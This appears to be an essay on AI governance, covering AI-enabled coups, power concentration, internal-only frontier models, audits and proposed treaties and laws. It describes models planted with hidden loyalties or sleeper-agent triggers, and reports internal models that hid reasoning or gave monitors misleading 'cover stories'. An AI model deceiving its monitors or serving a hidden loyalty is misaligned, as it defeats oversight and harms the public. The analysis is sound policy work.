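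They did less well at explaining the danger to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a "chaotic rollout" of warnings. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA made its urgent call about systems already in use, and on the same day US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts had trouble working out how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement was partly meant to clear up the confusion.

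The case shows that fierce competitors can withhold the same dangerous information, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Neither company had much to gain from publishing an attack on encryption that it used itself, and safer standards already existed. Keeping a method secret is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run while its competitors continue. Finally, only two discoverers were known. If each discoverer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing, and their errors were independent, the chance of a leak would be 19 percent with two discoverers and 65 percent with ten.

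Others may make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". A few days earlier, researchers at universities in Finland and China had credited Chinese AI models with helping them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies designed to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The report suggests that many people now have AI that is useful for this kind of search, and none of them has made any commitment to Anthropic or OpenAI. It does not suggest that anyone in China has found what the two American companies are keeping secret.

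The secrecy has probably given everyone else some time to upgrade, and how much that helps depends on how quickly they do it. Large technology companies may finish within months, while the organizations that bought cheap technology could take years. Upgrading also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored.

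## Whether a powerful central group can be held to account

If independent actors can't reliably prevent a shared catastrophe, some person or group may need the power to overrule them. Everyone else would then want a way to prevent abuse of that power. Constitutions and elections are supposed to do this, but when they have worked, it has been partly because nobody can run a country alone.

### Why rulers have needed other people

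In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took over Berlin with rebel troops. Many civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

People who are deciding whether to obey also watch each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of armed forces, draws on earlier research into coups to argue that military units respond to visible signs of who is in control and who has support. A plotter therefore has to win over many people at about the same time, any of whom might reveal the plot.

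AI could do much of the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and it might be easier to make obedient than they are. Unlike a general with human troops, a developer could rehearse a coup with an AI a thousand times, replace the versions that hesitate, make the rest forget the rehearsals, and then copy the most obedient version into every drone.

Elections partly depend on the same need for people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Soldiers and tax collectors will normally stop obeying a president who loses an election and tries to stay in office. If AI systems do those jobs and obey only him, losing the vote may not remove him.

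This change will probably be uneven, because replacing police officers takes many robots, while replacing a ministry's analysts takes only software. AI could strengthen the old check if it refused unlawful orders more reliably than frightened soldiers do. Much therefore depends on whom the AI obeys and whether anyone else can tell.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group could use AI to seize a country. They think this danger is about as important as a takeover by misaligned AI, and much more neglected. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the people who control it. Solving alignment would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI but leave a coup possible, because plotters need an AI that reliably does what they want.

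The first route is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military robots put presidential orders first, or fill the civil service with AI systems that help spy on opponents. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to require that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no single person to command enough military AI to seize power.

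Rules like these would be most useful against a sudden, obviously illegal coup. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders gradually extend their powers. A leader might pack a court, which might then approve an emergency decree. An AI that followed the law could help with every step. An AI that judged for itself what the constitution meant might refuse, but it would be harder to correct if its judgement was bad.

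AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to train a new model that appears to serve everyone but secretly serves the head of the company. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army might buy one. Very few people would need to know about it. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The proposed safeguard is for independent experts to examine the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Companies would also need security that stops even senior executives from making secret changes.

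Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model. They might use it to hack military systems or design new weapons. They could also give later models hidden loyalties, so the routes can combine. To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies share their AI's capabilities with several independent groups and tell outsiders what their models can do and how their computing power is used.

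In 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, an early example of restricted access. The forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* argues that such a model reduces the number of people a group needs to cause targeted disruption. That makes some kinds of coup more plausible, although disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it. Someone who shut down a capital's electricity for a day would still need people or machines to carry out their orders afterward.

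### How likely extreme concentration is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter from November 2026, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so AI systems do what the people controlling them intend.

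Presidents and other national leaders play a part in over half of that 23 percent. In the likeliest two scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. In the first, the autocracy's ruler would already answer to few people at home and would no longer have strong rivals abroad. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. They are less likely mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

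An alliance between a president and a company would remove that obstacle, because the government would be helping. This is a serious problem for a national AI project, which would bring the two together on purpose. It adds to Hadshar and Davidson's reasons for doubting that a single Western project is a good idea.

Ajeya Cotra is less confident that a government could restrain a company. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that if an intelligence explosion gave one company a huge lead, the police and the army might depend on its AI to protect them from other AI. If that company were Anthropic, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". One of her readers thought it much more likely that the government would take at least partial control of the companies, and that the executive branch would then have a lot of say over the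 AI's goals. That is closer to the Forethought newsletter's view.

The figures rest heavily on judgement, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can make a guess easier to criticize, but small errors in the parts can compound. If a route requires four steps and each has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the route has about a 6 percent chance. At 60 percent per step the total is about 13 percent, and at 40 percent it is under 3 percent.

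The 23 percent is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Someone who gave the first an 80 percent chance, and the second a 50 percent chance if the first happened, would multiply the three numbers and get about 9 percent. The 9 percent excludes any chance of a small group taking control without those conditions. It also excludes rule by a party of 500 people, though the difference might not matter to most of the world. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it gives a reason to worry about presidents as well as chief executives.

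### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

In late November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

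Keeping a dangerous model private would make it harder for criminals to use, but it would give a few people exclusive access while the policy lasted. If Kokotajlo is right, outsiders already learn of new capabilities months late, and they might never catch up if releases stopped. The company could still use its best model to build a better one, so the gap could grow while the public model stayed the same.

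Outsiders would have trouble telling an executive who wanted to seize power from one who was honestly worried about safety, since both would restrict access and cite security. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. That fear is mostly about releasing models too soon, but people who have it also have little reason to trust executives with a monopoly.

Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company explained who outside it could stop its leaders from misusing an internal model.

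Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, which would directly address exclusive access. But if the staff are right that some models are too dangerous to release, the company would have to either release a dangerous model or stop using it. Stopping might be quite good, since a company would no longer gain from building a model it couldn't safely sell. But the company also couldn't use that model for safety research, and an outside body would have to check that it wasn't using the model secretly.

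Companies could release products for particular fields, such as science or business, without releasing the general model behind them. People would get some of the benefits, but an AI assistant for chemists wouldn't help a legislature find out what the company was doing with the full model.

A better compromise might be to give a few public bodies access to the full model. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured making sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems. Legislators could use theirs to read thousands of pages of military contracts, and judges could use theirs to check whether an agency had obeyed a ruling. But these branches would be much less independent than they looked if they all used the same company's model and it had a hidden loyalty.

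### Widening control over a few systems

Some people reply that power has to be concentrated to some extent. They argue that if superintelligence makes it easy to design weapons that can kill everyone, somebody has to stop superintelligence from spreading. Enforcing that limit takes power, and it takes more as training gets cheaper and more people can afford to break the rules.

Even if defences could eventually keep up, they would have to be in place before a model was released, because nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it. So even a plan to give everyone a superintelligence would probably begin with a period in which a few people controlled it. On this view, the useful task is to give more people a say over those few systems.

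A legislature could vote on an AI's priorities, or the AI could consult digital representatives of the voters. Developers could also train it to follow certain rules no matter who is in charge, and try to ensure that it still follows them as it becomes more capable. A president and a company's leaders would then share control with people elected to oppose them.

This reply makes a good case for strong enforcement against dangerous projects, but a weaker one for letting the same people run everything else. An agency that can shut down a data centre doesn't need to choose a superintelligence's goals. The plan is also weakest at the start, because whoever leads the project during its first months could give the AI a hidden loyalty before the legislature votes, and later votes would then have no real effect.

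Some defenders of concentration argue that even a single ruler might not be so bad, because superintelligence would make it very cheap to look after people. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size and the ruler gave away 0.1 percent of it, everyone else would share ten times what the world produces now. But nobody could force the ruler to keep giving, or to help a group the ruler hated. A ruler whom nobody could contradict might also become less kind over time, since most people behave well partly because they have to live with others who can object.

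### What would enforce the checks

A charter can require a project's leaders to share power, but someone has to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in the job within five days. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, the board's legal power had little effect once the staff refused to go along with it. If AI did most of the staff's work, whoever could give the AI orders might win such a dispute.

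Courts, backed by the police, normally enforce a charter. But they work slowly, and Hadshar worries that checks and balances built for human speeds may not carry over to AI. If a project's AI did a year's worth of research every month, the company would no longer exist in the same form by the time a court reached a decision six months later.

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has even weaker enforcement. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board could therefore ignore an alarming audit, and the public might never hear about it.

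Dividing authority makes a takeover harder because plotters have to defeat more people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the condition that no single coalition can block every way of recovering. This is a hitting-set problem, which means finding the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every group.

Suppose a country has three ways to undo a seizure of power. A court can call on the police, the legislature can call on the army, and an emergency team can shut down the data centres. Each needs AI to work, and plotters can block it by capturing any one part of it:

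| Who supplies the AI | Fewest parts the plotters must capture |
| --- | --- |
| Three separate companies | 3 |
| One company for the police and army, another for the emergency team | 2 |
| One company for all three | 1 |

The country has the same formal division of powers in every row. MacAskill's international project faces the same problem. If the kill switches held by nine governments all ran the same software, one flaw could disable all of them.

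A powerful central group would be easier to hold to account if its AI stopped by default, as it would under Buterin's system of weekly approvals. A suspicious overseer would only have to withhold a signature, whereas an overseer with a kill switch would have to reach it and make it work. But this depends on the chips enforcing the rule, and a group that could hack them or build unrestricted ones would no longer need the signatures.

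Auditors have to find a problem before anyone can act on it. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading "cover story". An auditor might therefore need an AI about as capable as the one being examined, and the easiest source would be the company under audit. Auditors could use a slightly weaker model that they trusted more, but nobody knows how much weaker it could be and still work. They are likely to do best with access from the beginning, as outside evaluators now have at some companies, because they can watch a model's training while they still understand most of it. Their findings will matter only if a regulator or a court can still stop the project.

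Employees can refuse to help, resign or warn the public. This check still works to some extent, since the public learned of the debate over internal-only models from people who talked to a reporter. It gets weaker as AI takes over the research and fewer employees know what is going on. Staff may also use their power to support a leader, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

AI systems that do research could take over part of this job if they refused to help anyone evade security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model, as Davidson and his co-authors propose. They would be hard to bribe or threaten. But the company would train them, so its leaders might be able to remove the refusal first. Cotra therefore wants internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to retrain the model in secret, and an outside body to check those controls. That body would have to start work while the company still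 needed its human engineers, who could tell the inspectors if someone tried to get around the controls.

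## Arrangements that centralize some decisions and distribute others

Different people can train an AI, sell it, inspect it and decide when to stop it. Several plans give some of these jobs to a single authority and leave the rest to independent companies or governments. The safety of such a plan depends on which decisions it centralizes and on whether anyone could stop the central authority from taking over the others.

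### One project that trains and many companies that sell

Some strategists would let a single Western project do all the pretraining of the largest models. The project would test them for catastrophic risks and could build AI agents to help with its research, but strict rules would ban it from doing anything else. More than five companies would then adapt its models, turn them into products, test those products for particular uses and sell them.

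This would end the race among Western companies to train ever larger models. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and the project couldn't charge them monopoly prices or spend enormous profits on lobbying.

Supporters of the idea accept that the ban on other activities might be hard to enforce. The project would keep the agents that can do AI research, the ability that matters most in an intelligence explosion, and its leaders could improve those agents for months before giving the companies anything. A hidden loyalty planted during pretraining might also end up in every company's products. And the project could still be racing against China.

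Another way to divide the work is by what the AI can do. One of the notes in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a project. The note acknowledges that developers may not be able to separate the abilities. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 add to the doubt, because a model that can find a new algorithm for 3-SAT by itself may be close to finding better ways to train AI.

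### A treaty that forbids the largest training runs

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a multinational consortium to develop AGI and a global cap on the computing power used to train a model. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has a cap but no consortium. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops everyone from building superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries paused.

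The treaty sets two limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.

Training runs below the ban's threshold need no permission, and people can keep using existing models. The threshold is a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's project would require permits. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

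To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the few companies that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². So the owner of a small, legal cluster could secretly carry out a run that needed approval, though probably not one that broke the outright ban.

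Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The treaty therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

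That may have been a reasonable plan in 2025, but AI now does some of the research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Interviewing researchers wouldn't reveal what a company's AI had discovered overnight. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once an AI can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty has to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive inspections.

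An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. With two members, each could presumably block the other. Other countries would join for security and access to AI, or to avoid sanctions. Many of them would have little say over the rules, contrary to one of Ostrom's design principles. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, coalition members could take stronger action to disrupt it.

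Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they think the present race is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The treaty could fail if a member secretly built superintelligence, or if other leaders merely suspected this and left to build their own. A country that openly broke the rules could also move quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips would delay such a country greatly, perhaps by a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

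### A convention when AI speeds up its own development

In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposes leaving most of the rules to a convention held when an intelligence explosion begins. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point, and would host the convention during the pause to draft treaties. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive.

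The delegates would discuss limits on AI, ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and ways to protect democracy once armies no longer need soldiers. MacAskill thinks a month would be most useful at that point because the danger would be clearer and better AI could help with the negotiations. If the panel acted early enough, other countries could still threaten to withhold essential equipment. The United States could probably take a month without losing its lead, since Amodei puts its companies at most six to twelve months ahead of China's.

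The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was written almost entirely by the United States. He considered giving other countries more power but decided this would be much less feasible. If the United States then gained overwhelming power, nobody could make it keep its promises. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, or the treaties could require countries to develop AI together from then on.

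The convention would also be useful only if AI improved at a moderate speed. If the explosion took a few weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could probably cope. MacAskill's best guess is that it would take between several months and a few years. One reader worried that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress wasn't exploding. No such panel exists yet, but it would have to decide whether a finding like METR's was enough to start the pause, and experts could reasonably disagree.

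| Design | What is central | What is distributed | Who can block a step | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split project | Pretraining and tests for catastrophic risk | Products, sales and tests for particular uses | The project, by withholding a model | Its leaders use their research agents to gain power |
| MIRI's treaty | Limits on training and research | Permitted AI work, and much of the monitoring | The United States and China, and the officials who approve medium-sized runs | A secret project, or algorithms that need few chips |
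| MacAskill's convention | The decision to start, and the pause | Advice on the treaties | Mainly the United States | It starts too late, or the United States ignores the results |

### Plans A to D

Which of these designs is possible depends on what governments are willing to do. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, sorts strategies on this basis, using labels from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo:

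- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other is complying.
- **Plan B:** The US government takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement with China. It builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging projects that won't cooperate, and spends the lead on using AI to solve alignment.
- **Plan C:** Companies race with little government involvement, but one or more of the leaders worry about alignment and try to get far enough ahead to slow down later.
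- **Plan D:** Companies race, the leader isn't worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the danger.

Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the existential risk compared with Plan B, and that Plans C and D are worse still. But he thinks Plan A is the least likely.

His main objection to Plan B is that it has no good ending. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to a superhuman AI that might be misaligned. China could anticipate either outcome and start a war. The two countries could still make a deal, but by then they would have many more chips to track and would trust each other less. Plan B also gives leaders an excuse to keep the best models to themselves.

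Marsh wants the US government to prepare for a deal before it decides to make one. It could start a registry of AI chips and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Installing and checking this equipment would take a few thousand people. He also wants a small committee from both houses of Congress that can force company leaders to testify. These steps would be useful under several plans, although a list of the world's data centres could also help a government planning sabotage.

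In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI without restricting it much yet. This suits people who don't know which plan they will need, but it works only if governments later recognize when to act.

The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that trying to stop the race and trying to survive it are compatible. Its author thinks far more money goes to surviving it, so even people who doubt that a treaty is possible should often support work on one. A reader replied that the aims conflict, because people who aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to go faster. Another listed reasons someone might oppose a pause, including that a long one might become unstable and that the bureaucracy needed to run it could stifle useful work.

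### The measures of late 2026

The United States is closest to Plan C. Companies make most decisions, and several of their leaders say they are worried. There are a few small signs of Plan A, such as the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

The voluntary White House accord now has deadlines. The six companies that met officials on 3 December agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

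Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. These evaluators can find problems and warn people about them, but they can't stop a training run.

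Amodei wants a law with stronger powers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes his proposals, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

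Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research that makes future models more capable. It can use the model for safety work in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks this wait is hopelessly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months. Even these figures may overstate the delay, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait.

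Amodei's essay is also in some tension with his company's lobbying. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in October. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. About six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei called for a power to block even internal training. He may have changed his mind, but lawmakers should judge the company by the bill text it supports.

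*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose first version in July aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, hasn't formally joined the new one.

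| Measure | What is central | What is distributed | Who could stop a dangerous model | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Shared goals and deadlines | Each company's controls, auditor and board review | The company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Very little | Testing by several outside groups | The company | Only by agreement with each company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing outside Anthropic | Each company chooses its own wait | Anthropic | No |
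| Amodei's proposed law | Testing rules and limits on speed | Development, and some of the testing | The government or licensed testers | No, only an outline |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Testing by independent organizations | The government | Not yet law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Testing by independent organizations | The government | Not yet law |
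| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, and testing by government staff inside companies | Development | The commerce secretary | No, a discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with AI improving itself. It would let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. It is also the only one with a current Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei expects that AI may be able to build its own successors "in the near future", so the emergency power could matter more than the rest of the bill.

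### One discovery under three systems

Suppose a test halfway through a training run shows that the model can break into electricity companies' networks without help. Under any system, the developer's own testers will probably learn this first, and engineers can stop the run within minutes of being told to by somebody with authority. Systems differ in who else finds out and who can give that order. The times below are mostly rough guesses, because few existing rules set a deadline.

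In a single project, the testers tell the director, who can stop the run the same day. No domestic competitor will carry on with a similar run. If the director ignores the warning, the testers can go to the governing board or the government, either of which might take days or weeks to act. The testers might also stay quiet to protect their jobs. In MacAskill's international project, partner governments could use their kill switches within hours, but only if someone told them about the test. If the project only trained models for other companies to sell, those companies might learn only that the next model was late.

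Under the current voluntary system, the company's managers can also stop the run the same day, but their competitors can continue. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic would have a good chance of seeing the result, while those at OpenAI might see it only if it fell within their agreed scope. If the managers carried on, the evaluators could complain to them and later publish a report. Under the accord, a discovery on 5 December could wait 57 days for the board committee's first review, and longer if the company missed its target. A responsible company would tell its board immediately, and might pause training as OpenAI did in August, but nobody outside the company could force it to under the accord. If the SAFE AI Act were law, the commerce secretary could order a halt as soon as a government evaluator raised the alarm, perhaps within a day or two.

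Under MIRI's treaty, a legal run of more than 10²² operations would already be approved and monitored. If the developer had to share the test's results, inspectors might learn of it within a day, and the coalition could then withdraw its approval. It could also warn everyone else training a similar model, which would be a big improvement on the voluntary system. But lowering the limit for future runs would require the United States and China to agree, which could take months. A secret run would be much worse, because foreign governments might hear about it only from a spy or a whistleblower, and the developer could finish training before sanctions had any effect.

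The half-trained model would still be dangerous after the run stopped, because somebody could steal the saved file or keep using it. Under the treaty, inspectors would have to make sure nobody ran the file, even on a cluster small enough to be exempt from monitoring.
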